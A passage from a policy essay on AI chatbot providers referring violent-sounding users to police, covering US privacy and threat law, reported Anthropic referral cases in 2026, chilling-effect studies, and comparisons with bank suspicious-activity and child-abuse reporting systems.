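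Two years later, *Miller* held that customers had no Fourth Amendment interest in their bank records, including those the law had forced the banks to keep. Together, the two decisions let the government require a company to create a file on its customers and then obtain the file without a warrant. *Chatrie* makes it doubtful that the second step would work for chats. The first step is uncertain too, because a duty to keep every conversation would cover what people say about their fears and marriages as well as their dangerous plans, and *Shultz* approved nothing so broad. Such a duty would also prohibit designs that protect users by keeping data from the company. Google, for example, moved Location History onto users' phones in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer warrants like the one that caught Chatrie. A narrower duty, to preserve flagged conversations for a fixed period, would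 be easier to defend.

The table shows where US law seems to stand on each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Whose search is it? | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report | The provider's, if it searches for its own reasons | The report falls outside the Stored Communications Act's exceptions, officers read more than the reviewer did, or police direct the provider's monitoring |
| Mandated report | Probably the provider's, if it remains free not to search | A state law conflicts with the Stored Communications Act, or the duty is so broad that a provider can comply only by searching |
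| Mandated monitoring | Probably the government's | Courts strike down the law or exclude the evidence, because the scan covers everyone without a warrant or suspicion |
| Mandated recordkeeping | Probably nobody's until the police seek the records | Courts find a duty to keep all chats broader than *Shultz* allows, and require a warrant before police can see them |

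## What happens to the person reported

When a report about Marek reaches the police, an officer on duty has to work out who he is, where he is and how urgently to act. This triage depends heavily on what the provider sends. The officer needs the threatening messages with their times, and enough of the surrounding conversation, including the chatbot's replies, to judge the tone. The account name, phone number and recent IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) help find him. Someone at the company should also be reachable at night, because the officer may want to know whether the reviewer read three weeks of messages or only the last one.

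The police can then add information the provider lacks, such as earlier calls to the address or a past conviction. If they remain worried, they can phone Marek, go to his door or warn the manager. A visit does not by itself allow them to enter his home. In *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021), officers in Rhode Island had taken a man's guns from his home after his wife asked them to check on him. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the police's general role in looking after the community does not let them enter a home without a warrant. They can still enter without one in an emergency.

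Many US states also have "red flag" laws, under which a judge can order someone to give up their guns temporarily without any criminal charge. In Florida, only the police can ask for such an order. An order might suit Marek's case well, since it would remove the gun without proof of a crime. *Extreme Risk Protection Orders Intended to Prevent Mass Shootings* (Wintemute et al., 2019) describes 21 Californian cases in which an order followed a threat of a mass shooting. None of the threatened shootings had happened by the time the paper was written, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many the orders prevented.

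### The San Francisco case

The San Francisco user wrote his messages about Dario Amodei and an AR-15 rifle on a Friday afternoon in August 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that Anthropic called the city's police at 9 a.m. the next Tuesday and banned the account. A spokesperson described this as the company's safeguards "working as intended."

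The call came more than three and a half days after the message. If the man had meant it, he would have had the whole weekend and all of Monday to act. The delay might have a good explanation, such as reviewers checking the rest of the account, but Anthropic has not published one.

Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports that the company told officers the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic." According to The American Prospect, Anthropic refused to show them the messages, citing an internal policy. The officers therefore had only a summary, which sounds worse than the words news reports attribute to him. The emergency exception would have let Anthropic hand over the passage about the rifle if it believed the danger was real. Withholding the rest of his conversations protected his privacy, but the main effect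 of withholding that passage was to keep the police from checking whether the company had misread a joke.

As of September 4, the police had not arrested or charged the man, who says he was joking. Brinsa's December 1 account includes no later developments.

Anthropic had reasons to be nervous. Days after the August messages, according to Brinsa, guards stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed. But the company was also judging a threat against itself. It said in July, according to the American Prospect, that it tracks worrying behavior through a "person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Standard that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure to report people who should not be targets. When the provider is the one threatened, it could at least have a reviewer outside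 its security team decide whether the threat is credible.

### The Florida case

At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday, September 26, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office right away. At 1:07 the next morning, she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance, that she was done, and that she had gotten a new gun that day. After Anthropic reported her, deputies arrested her at home without incident. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) gives the times and wording of the messages from press coverage of the arrest report.

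Court records list a felony charge dated September 30, under a Florida law against written threats. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. No published account gives the time of Anthropic's report, but it must have come within about four days of the first message. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted the conversation as at least the third of its kind to reach police since August.

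According to Constantin, the court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant enters a plea, for November 2. Brinsa, writing a month after that date, mentions only the arrest and the charge.

The case for a referral was stronger here than in San Francisco. She had named a place, claimed to have a weapon and said she would act at once. By the second message, almost 20 hours had passed and she hadn't carried out the first threat, but the new gun was a good reason to keep worrying. A reviewer who read both messages that Sunday would have been right to call the police.

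Whether the state should prosecute her is a separate question. News coverage does not mention whether deputies found the gun or any sign of preparation. The sheriff's office was the alleged target, yet its own deputies arrested her and its intelligence detective took over the case. A neighboring agency could have investigated without that conflict of interest.

According to the sheriff, the woman later said she uses AI like a "diary." He responded by warning everyone else who does this that "you are never truly anonymous."

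### When the user is in another country

In a conversation with Claude on November 24, a man in his 40s in Namyangju, near Seoul, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he seems to have been joking, after getting frustrated with the chatbot's answers. Lin and Yang (2026), in the Global Times article *惊动FBI*, add that he also talked of sending explosives by freight. Anthropic gave his message and account information to the FBI, which alerted the South Korean police. They traced him through his IP address.

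Officers arrived at about 11 a.m. on December 2, with a tactical unit standing by. They found no explosives and closed the case. Lin and Yang cite a report by the broadcaster MBC that the police were still studying whether they could punish someone for what they say to an AI.

The visit came eight days after the threat, which would have been far too late if the bomb were real. It shows that a foreign police force can act on a tip that contains little more than a message and an IP address. But an officer acting on such a tip may be unable to question the reviewer who read the conversation, and a translated outburst is easy to misjudge.

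The Brazilian referral that OpenAI cites as a success also went through the FBI. The defense lawyer's complaint about the missing chatbot replies matters more when a report reaches another country this way, because a foreign court may struggle to get the replies from an American company. Without them, the court cannot tell whether the man raised the idea of killing his son himself or was answering a suggestion.

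A small police force may have two officers on duty and nobody who has seen a chatbot log before, so the easiest response is to send both officers to the user's home. Worse, some governments treat angry words about officials as terrorism. A provider that reports through the FBI does not control which foreign agency eventually receives the user's name, or what that agency does with it.

### Can words typed to a machine be a threat?

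The Florida charge rests on section 836.10 of the state's statutes, which TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026) summarizes. Prosecutors must show that someone sent, posted or transmitted a written or electronic record that threatened to kill or injure a person or to carry out a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. They must also show that the person did this in a way that allowed another person to view the record. The law does not require the intended victim to see the threat or feel afraid.

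The difficult requirement for prosecutors is that another person may view the record. They can argue that Anthropic's staff may read conversations, and did in this case. The problem is that this reading would also cover a diary in an online word processor, since it sits on a company's servers, where an employee could open it.

The history of the statute favors a narrower reading. In *J.A.W. v. State* (2016), a Florida appeals court threw out a case against a student who had tweeted about shooting up a school, because the law then covered only threats sent to the person threatened or a family member. Legislators later extended it to records that others may view, so that it would cover threats on social media, which other people can see as soon as they are posted.

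The First Amendment also requires proof of the speaker's state of mind in a prosecution for threats. The defendant in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) had sent hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages to a singer. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that a state cannot convict someone of making threats just because a reasonable person would find the words frightening. Prosecutors must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker was aware of a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence and went ahead anyway.

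A user who believes that only software will read her words can hardly be aware that they might frighten a reader. If the Florida woman said that she used Claude as a diary, that remark may be her best defense. Prosecutors could answer that Anthropic warned her in its privacy policy, and that "last chance" sounds like an ultimatum meant for someone. Few people read privacy policies, though, so the policy is weak evidence of what she knew. But this defense will weaken over time, because each widely reported arrest makes it harder for the next user to claim ignorance.

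The California case *People v. Felix* (2001) is a close human parallel. A man told a jail psychologist that he wanted to kill his former girlfriend, and the psychologist warned her. The appeals court reversed his conviction for that threat because the evidence did not show that he had meant it to reach her. California law requires that the speaker intend the words to be taken as a threat and that the victim be in sustained fear. These requirements may help explain why the San Francisco user faced no charge, though the police have not given their reasons.

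*Felix* does not bind a Florida court, and Florida's law is broader, but the reasoning in *Felix* still seems sound for chatbots. The law punishes threats largely because they frighten people and disrupt lives, and the sheriff's office in Florida learned of this one only because Anthropic passed it on. This reasoning would not protect someone who is really preparing an attack, since the laws on attempted murder, conspiracy and illegal weapons don't depend on who reads the plan.

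### Asking a judge before punishing the words

Cheon and colleagues' criterion on later use is that the state should separately control punishment for the conversation itself. They borrowed it from the US law on treatment for drug and alcohol addiction, under which prosecutors cannot use a patient's treatment records against the patient without consent or a court order. Under the accompanying regulations, the judge must consider, among other things, whether the crime is extremely serious and whether investigators could get the information another way. Congress wanted people with addictions to seek treatment without fear that their records would be used to convict them.

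Such a rule for chatbots would let officers act on a report immediately. They could visit Marek, warn his manager and ask for an order to take his gun. But prosecutors would need a judge's permission before charging him with a crime that consisted only of what he had typed. A state legislature or Congress would have to create the rule, since a provider cannot bind a prosecutor.

One objection is that judges already review arrests, bail and evidence, so another hearing would add delay when speed matters most. If someone has threatened a mass shooting, the police may not yet be able to prove any other crime, and the charge for the threat may be their only means of holding him while they look for the weapon. The comparison with addiction clinics is also imperfect, because clinics promise confidentiality to bring patients in, while AI companies publish warnings that they may report users.

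The special hearing need not cause a long delay. Florida already brings people before a judge within 24 hours of an arrest, and the same judge could decide the matter then. The existing hearings don't address the main concern, because the judge decides whether there is enough evidence of a crime, and a confession in a diary can easily provide it. The proposal seems worth adopting when the conversation is the whole offense. If officers find a gun, a map of the warehouse and the manager's work schedule, the messages become evidence of something else Marek did, and a special hearing would protect very little.

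Such a rule might also make reviewers' decisions easier. They could report a worrying conversation earlier if they knew the likely result was a visit rather than a felony charge. But they might then report weaker cases too.

### What a mistake can cost

The worst outcome of a mistaken report is that officers kill someone. In December 2017, a hoax caller told police in Wichita, Kansas, that a man had shot his father and was holding hostages. An officer shot and killed Andrew Finch, who had nothing to do with the call, at his own front door. A provider reports in good faith after a reviewer has read the conversation, so a death should be much less likely. But the responding officers may also expect an armed man who has said he will kill. No injuries were reported in the San Francisco, Florida or South Korean cases.

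A police visit is more dangerous for some people than for others. In the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings from 2015 to 2024, officers killed Black Americans at more than twice the rate of white Americans. Roughly a fifth of all those killed showed signs of mental illness. Many people who tell a chatbot about violence are probably in a mental health crisis, so the users whom providers report may be more likely than average to be harmed by a visit.

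Even a peaceful visit leaves records. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (TechSpot and Wilkins, 2026) gave the Florida woman's full name within a week of her arrest, before any trial. If prosecutors drop the charge, she may be able to have the court record expunged, but the news stories will remain. The San Francisco man was not charged, but he appears in a police report that a newspaper obtained. The South Korean man's details have passed through the FBI and his country's police, and closing a case does not erase their records.

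These three cases are a poor guide to how often such things happen. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026), quoting Downing, notes that Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 leaves out the referrals the company makes itself. Outsiders mostly hear of a referral when the police announce it or a reporter finds it. A visit that terrified a harmless person or persuaded someone to hand over a gun may never become public.

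### Whether reporting makes people stop talking

Fear of being reported may also silence people who are never reported. The best evidence that surveillance changes lawful behavior comes from studies of Edward Snowden's June 2013 revelations.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. The subjects came from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The study compared the level and trend of views before and after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. Views had been rising, but they dropped suddenly after the revelations, by roughly 20% to 30% depending on the measure, and kept falling. Comparison groups of less sensitive articles showed no similar drop.

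Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google's data on how often people searched for 282 terms. Paid raters scored each term for how likely it was to get someone into trouble with the US government and how personally sensitive it was. After the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, Americans searched less for the terms rated likely to cause trouble. The drop was small, about two points on Google's 100-point index in an early version of the study. In the later version, which covered the United States and 40 of its trading partners, people abroad also searched less for personally sensitive terms.

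Both studies compare behavior before and after a single event, so something else in mid-2013 could explain part of the change. The comparison articles and terms make that less likely. Together, the results are good evidence that some people avoid harmless subjects when they think the government is watching.

These findings carry over to chatbots only in part. The Snowden revelations received months of worldwide coverage, while most chatbot users have probably never heard of the arrest in Bonita Springs. Someone who wants help at 5 a.m. may also type despite the risk. But a private confession is more sensitive than a search for "car bomb," and in the Florida case one led to a felony charge. The patients who hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians are a closer comparison, since they too were seeking help.

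People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may be especially easy to silence. Some have unwanted thoughts of hurting a child or partner, which horrify them and they have no wish to act on. They have good reason to discuss these thoughts with someone, and they may already be terrified that the police will misunderstand.

A provider could measure the effect by applying Penney's method to its own logs. It would count conversations about violent feelings before and after a widely reported arrest, and compare the change with that in conversations about other sensitive subjects, such as debt or illness. A drop in explicit plans could just mean that attackers had switched tools, but a drop in requests for help with anger or unwanted thoughts would be much clearer evidence that the arrest had frightened away people who needed to talk.

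## What bank reporting shows about too many reports

US banks have long reported suspicious customers to the government, and their record shows how a strict duty to report can affect the reports themselves. Banks and other financial businesses now file about 13,000 reports a day, while OpenAI refers a little over two users a day to the authorities. Banks also risk enormous fines if they fail to report, but US law does not yet put similar pressure on AI providers to report violent users.

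### How a bank reports a customer

The bank reporting system is based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which the Treasury administers through its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how the system works.

When someone opens an account, the bank must collect and check their name, date of birth, address and identification number, and learn what the account is for. Suppose a café owner tells the bank to expect about $2,000 in cash a week, then deposits $9,500 in cash on each of three days in a row. The bank's monitoring software flags the change, and an analyst looks into it. The owner may have sold a van, or may have split up a larger sum to avoid a currency transaction report, which banks must file with FinCEN for every cash transaction above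 $10,000. Splitting up a deposit to avoid that report is a crime called structuring.

The analyst's findings go to whoever decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank must file one if the activity involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), the bank has 30 days to file after it detects the relevant facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

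The bank may not tell the customer about the report. Law360's *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs* describes a September 2026 statement from regulators that banks can discuss possible fraud with a reported customer as long as they keep the SAR secret. A federal safe harbor protects the bank from lawsuits by the customer over the report, but not from fines over reports it failed to make.

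The SAR then goes into FinCEN's database, where an investigator may find it years later by searching for the café owner's name. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that 464 federal, state and local agencies have direct access. These agencies, together with federal agencies that have connected the data to their own systems, ran more than 63.9 million searches that year. They need no warrant because, under *Miller*, customers have no constitutional claim to privacy in their bank records.

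FinCEN received 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which also uses FinCEN data, gives a lower total of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025. The different start dates can't explain such a large gap, so the two totals probably count different things, but both are rising. Banks and credit unions file a little over half of the reports, and casinos, money-transfer companies and others file the rest.

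### How many reports help the police

Nobody knows what share of suspicious activity reports (SARs) helps an investigation. The published figures run from 4% to over 90% because they measure different things. The 4% figure comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for them. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) covers only the reports on large cash transactions, which banks must file whether or not anything looks wrong.

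| Source | Result | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Policy Institute | 4% of SARs (the median bank, 2017) | Investigators contacted the bank about the report |
| GAO, on cash reports | 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023 | Someone opened the report in FinCEN's portal |
| FinCEN, on tax investigators | 11.7% of the criminal cases they opened in 2025 | The case began with a bank report of some kind |
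| GAO, on federal staff | More than 72% of staff at six agencies | The person used bank reports at some time from 2015 to 2018 |
| FinCEN, on tax investigators | 88.6% of the criminal cases they opened in 2025 | At least one report named the main suspect |
| FinCEN, on database users | 91% of about 1,400 users | The user called the data valuable |

Europol, the European Union's police agency, studied whether European reports led to further investigation. This is yet another standard, so its results are not comparable with these either.

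The bank lobby's figure probably understates how useful SARs are, because an investigator can read one without calling the bank. In the same survey, the 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. If one in 25 of those SARs led to a call from an investigator, then about one alert in 625 did.

The high figures are a poor measure of how useful the typical report is. An investigator who found one helpful SAR in four years counts toward GAO's 72%, no matter how many useless ones the database held. FinCEN's satisfaction survey is even weaker evidence. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that only 2% to 10% of the people FinCEN surveyed from 2018 to 2022 replied, and those who like the database may be the most likely to answer.

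Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, usually find a SAR on someone they are already investigating, but they seldom open an investigation because of one. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticizes the system, estimates that the agency opened about 2,631 investigations in 2025. FinCEN's percentages imply that roughly 275 of them began with a SAR. Other agencies also open cases from SARs, so the national total is higher, but it probably accounts for only a small part of the 4.8 million SARs.

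After half a century of bank reporting, the government still cannot say how often it works. Better figures would require agencies to record what they do with each report, but GAO found in 2022 that most did not, according to the ABA Banking Journal. FinCEN therefore could not tell banks which reports had been useful. GAO also asked the Justice Department to produce government-wide data on how money-laundering investigations end, but the office building the database for this closed in July 2025.

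### Why fines for missed cases produce too many reports

The government may fine a bank for failing to report a money launderer, but not for reporting an honest customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) presents an economic model of the consequences.

In the model, a bank examines a transaction and judges how suspicious it looks. The government cannot see that judgment, so it decides how hard to investigate based only on whether the bank filed a report. If the government uncovers a crime that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

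A simplified version shows how the bank decides. Let *p* be the chance that the transaction is criminal, *c* the cost of filing a report and *F* the fine. If every missed crime eventually comes to light, staying silent costs the bank *pF* on average, so the bank reports whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{F}$$

If a report costs $100 and the fine for missing a crime is $1 million, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 0.01% chance of being criminal, or 1 in 10,000. If the fine is $10 million, the cut-off falls to 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. In reality, many missed crimes never come to light, which raises the cut-off. If the government discovers one in ten, a $1 million fine gives a cut-off of 0.1%, which is still a very weak suspicion.

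Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are criminal, and its staff judge 90% of each kind correctly. They will flag 90 criminal transactions and 990 honest ones. If the bank reports only these 1,080 transactions, 8.3% of its reports will concern real crimes. The other 8,920 include ten criminal transactions, or about 0.11%. If each report costs $100, leaving these unreported is cheaper only if the fine for failing to report a crime is below roughly $89,000. Above that, it is cheaper to report all 10,000, and only 1% of the reports will concern crimes, the same share as if the police had picked transactions at random.

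In Takáts's model, the police investigate each transaction in proportion to the chance that it is criminal. With the numbers above, they would catch about seven and a half times as many launderers when the bank reports selectively as when it reports everything, with the same average effort per transaction. Fines help at first, because without them the bank has no reason to watch its customers. But once fines are high enough to make the bank report everything, prosecutions fall back to their level without fines.

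One result, awkward for lawmakers, is that the fine for failing to report should be lower when the crime is more harmful. The government investigates serious crimes harder and so discovers more of what banks missed, which already gives banks a stronger reason to report. Murder is an extreme case. The police nearly always learn of a mass shooting, and they now look for the killer's chatbot history, so a provider that missed the danger is unlikely to escape notice.

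The US data loosely fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and SAR filings rose steeply. Yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned of "defensive filing," in which banks reported activity "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious." One bank had mistakenly reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate. But these are national totals over a few years, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks.

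*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) examined what Italian banks reported before and after government inspections, using other banks for comparison. Inspected banks filed more reports, particularly if the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This is still compatible with Takáts's model if Italian banks had been reporting too little. The type of pressure may also matter, since an inspector looks at how a bank does its work, while a fine for one missed launderer punishes a single bad outcome.

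Examiners can also encourage bad reports if they count the wrong things. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the Senate in 2018 on behalf of the banking industry, says that US examiners judged large banks by the number of alerts and SARs they produced, without considering whether these had helped an investigation. *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, an article by the law firm Adams & Reese, says that many SARs described unusual but lawful behavior and left out what investigators needed. Both sources represent or advise banks, but their complaints match FinCEN's warning about defensive reporting, which means reporting weak cases to avoid blame for missing a strong one.

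Takáts recommends lower fines and perhaps a fee for every report. The fee would make banks consider how each weak report makes strong ones harder to find. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, so that the industry would lose no money but each bank would still have a reason to file fewer reports. Regulators could also promise a period without fines to banks with good reporting systems.

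### What the United States is changing

FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, across only three cases. But the Treasury has begun telling banks that they do not need to report so much.

In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators clarified that a bank does not have to file a SAR just because a deposit is close to $10,000, carry out a separate review of a customer after filing a SAR, or document a decision not to file. The last point matters for defensive reporting because a bank that has to explain in writing every decision not to file will often find it easier to file.

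In 2000, FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. The suggestion did not change the law, but over time people came to read it as a requirement to review reported customers. AI providers could easily treat an official's letter about violent users as a requirement too.

A larger reform, still only a proposal, would let banks concentrate on their riskier business. FinCEN (2026) proposed it in April 2026. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* quotes the proposal's acknowledgment that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. Once a bank has set up a proper program, regulators would generally reserve serious penalties for "significant or systemic failures." This is close to Takáts's remedy because it would lower the expected fine for missing a single launderer without excusing a bank that never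 looked. In late October, Haque (2026) reported in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* that people still disagreed about whether the overhaul would make supervision smarter or just weaker.

The consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the April proposal does not change the rules for SARs themselves. Those rules may change separately. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is considering higher dollar thresholds and some allowance for how long a bank has known a customer. Doubling the thresholds would have cut banks' SARs by 21% and their cash reports by 65% in 2018, according to a FinCEN analysis that GAO cites. Law enforcement agencies told GAO that they feared losing useful information. In November 2026, FinCEN also proposed new rules on how banks check who their customers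 are. The FDIC (2026), a bank regulator, welcomed the proposal as giving banks more flexibility.

It is too early to tell whether these measures are improving the reports, because the October 2025 guidance came out after fiscal year 2025 had ended. None of the measures would charge banks for weak reports.

### Customers who lose their accounts

A customer who has done nothing wrong may still lose their account, partly because SARs are expensive to file. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* cites a survey by the bank lobby that found each SAR took an average of 21 hours, more than ten times FinCEN's estimate. If the café owner keeps setting off alerts, the account may cost the bank more than it earns. Closing it saves staff time and removes the risk of a fine. GAO found that some of the banks it studied limited their riskier business to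 control such costs. Because the bank cannot reveal the SAR, the owner may never learn which deposits raised suspicion or get a chance to explain the van.

Figures on account closures are scarce, but some exist for cannabis businesses, which many states allowed before federal law did. FinCEN requires banks that serve these businesses to file SARs even when they see nothing suspicious. The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025) says that about 80% of these SARs flagged no suspicious activity, while about 13% recorded that the bank had ended its relationship with the customer. The 13% is a share of reports, not of customers, and some of the closures may have been justified. Still, the figures show a large reporting burden and a steady loss of accounts among businesses that were legal in their own states.

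AI providers already close accounts far more freely than banks do. Anthropic banned 11.4 million in six months. Losing a chatbot is usually less serious than losing the bank account that receives one's wages, and the user can move to a competitor. But fines for every killer they missed would give providers a good reason to ban crime novelists, people with unwanted violent thoughts and anyone else whose conversations repeatedly triggered the detection software. A company that charges these users $20 a month or nothing would find few of them worth the cost of a careful review.

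### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Banks have two advantages in finding criminals that AI providers lack. They have checked who their customers are, so a SAR usually gives the police a real name and address. An AI provider may know only an email address, a phone number and an IP address, and cannot be sure who was typing. Banks also work with structured data, so software can add up deposits and compare them with $10,000. A provider has no comparable number for separating an angry employee from a dangerous one. Banks still produce millions of reports that rarely start an investigation, and AI providers under the same pressure would probably do worse.

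Chats can be better evidence than transactions because people sometimes say what they intend. Marek's message about the gun and his manager is far more informative than three deposits of $9,500. The best referrals should therefore be much stronger evidence than a typical SAR. A provider can also include the threatening messages in its referral, so referrals need not be as uninformative as the reports in Takáts's model. Anthropic gave up that advantage in the San Francisco case by withholding the messages.

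Timing matters even more. A bank can take 30 days to file a SAR because money leaves a trail, which investigators can follow long afterward to recover some of the funds. In fiscal year 2025, a FinCEN program that tries to recover stolen funds received reports of $362.6 million in losses. Its partners froze half of the money, and $95.5 million went back to the victims. A report about Marek that arrives 30 days late may help convict him, but it won't help his manager.

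This difference undermines the main argument for copying the banking system. Judging by the tax agency's figures, SARs seem most useful as an archive where investigators look up people they already suspect. An AI provider's report has to alert police to someone they are not yet watching, which SARs do less often.

An archive of chats would also be far more intrusive than one of bank deposits. De Mello Barreto suggests deleting such data after a set period unless a warrant preserves it, and allowing police to use it only to prevent catastrophic harm. Those limits seem necessary, but a chat archive subject to them would lack much of what makes the bank database useful to investigators.

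The way banks share information might be worth adapting. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to share information with one another about suspected money laundering or terrorism, and over 65,000 SARs in fiscal year 2025 mentioned such sharing. AI companies could use a similar arrangement to warn each other about banned users, as de Mello Barreto recommends. But sharing would also spread mistakes, since a novelist whom one company mistook for a dangerous user could lose access to several chatbots.

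False reports of violence do more damage than false bank reports. An unread SAR sits in a database, and the café owner may never notice it. Police cannot leave a death threat unread, so they have to visit many harmless people or start ignoring the reports. With the 0.01% cut-off, officers following up the weakest cases reported would visit 9,999 harmless people for every real attacker.

Automation would lower the cut-off further, because a language model can draft a referral for very little money. Takáts warned in 2006 that cheaper reporting could lead to more crying wolf. With a $1 million penalty, reducing the cost of a report from $100 to $1 lowers the cut-off to one in a million. Charging a fee for each report might not fix this, because companies as large as OpenAI would barely notice a small fee, and a large one might discourage a report that could save someone's life. Requiring a person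 to read the conversation before every referral would work better, because it would improve the judgment about whether the user is dangerous as well as making each report more expensive.

OpenAI made a little over 200 referrals in a quarter, so it does not seem to be flooding the police yet, though lawsuits over missed attackers may push providers to report more. The warning sign in Takáts's bank data was that reports kept rising while prosecutions fell. Outsiders could look for the same pattern among AI providers if OpenAI published what the police did with its referrals as well as how many it made.

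## What child-abuse reporting shows about report quality

Section 2258A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires chatbot companies, as well as social networks and email services, to report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible" after they learn of it. Police can do nothing with many of these reports, even though the reported file is usually illegal in itself, which should make them much easier to use than reports of worrying conversations.

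### A duty to report but not to search

The statute lets each provider decide whether to look for the material and mostly lets it decide what to put in a report. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a Stanford University study (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), shows how differently companies use that freedom. In 2023, Facebook filed 17.8 million reports and Apple filed 267, although many Apple products hold users' content. The messaging app Telegram, which wasn't searching for the material, filed none. A low count may therefore mean only that a company isn't looking.

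In 2024, Congress passed the REPORT Act, which requires providers to also report child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which someone communicates with a child to commit a sexual offense. Providers must keep the reported material for a year, up from 90 days. The Act also raised the fines for knowingly failing to report. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* lists the maximum for services with at least 100 million monthly users as $850,000 for a first offense and $1 million for a repeat offense.

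The statute sets no fine for a useless report, so providers have the same incentive as banks to report when in doubt. Grossman and colleagues give the example of an explicit picture of a 22-year-old who could pass for 17. The provider reports the picture because it may have broken the law if it doesn't and the person turns out to be 17.

### From a match to a detective's desk

Most detection starts with a file's digital fingerprint, or hash. An exact hash no longer matches if someone resizes the picture, so companies also use "perceptual" hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which match altered copies but occasionally also match unrelated pictures. Companies use classifiers to look for images that nobody has cataloged yet. Within 90 minutes of turning on PhotoDNA, one company had enough matches, many of them false, to keep its small review team busy for eight months.

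A provider can submit a report without anyone opening the file. A box on the form, "File Viewed by Company," records whether a person did. If the box is empty, NCMEC's staff will not open the file, because of the *Ackerman* and *Wilson* rulings, and many police officers get a warrant before opening it.

NCMEC tries to work out where the user is. If it can trace a report to a particular part of the United States, it usually sends the report to one of 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children. The task force investigates, passes the case to a trained detective in a local department, or closes it. The detective may need several subpoenas just to learn who was using an IP address, then a warrant for the rest of the account. Under the old 90-day rule, some companies had deleted the account data before the warrant arrived.

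### How many reports AI companies file

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports, nearly all from companies. Five companies filed more than three-quarters of them, and 77% concerned users outside the United States. About 1.5 million reports, or 7%, had some link to generative AI.

AI companies' own counts are rising quickly:

| Company | Period | Sent to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|
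| OpenAI | January–June 2025 | 75,027 reports |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 reports |
| Anthropic | January–June 2025 | 613 pieces of content |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 5,005 pieces of content |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 15,079 reports |
| Amazon AI Services, according to NCMEC | All of 2025 | More than 1.1 million reports |

If the CyberTipline is still receiving reports at the 2025 rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together now file a little over 1% of them. Google's latest figure, 53,000 reports in 30 days, covers the whole company and does not separate its chatbot from its other services (Brooks, 2026, *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*).

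The increases don't show that more people are misusing chatbots, because Anthropic also changed its detection methods and what it counts. It used only hash matching in early 2025 and added classifiers later that year. Hash matches still produced 84% of its reports in the first half of 2026, and the classifier for new images produced 13%.

### A million reports the police could not use

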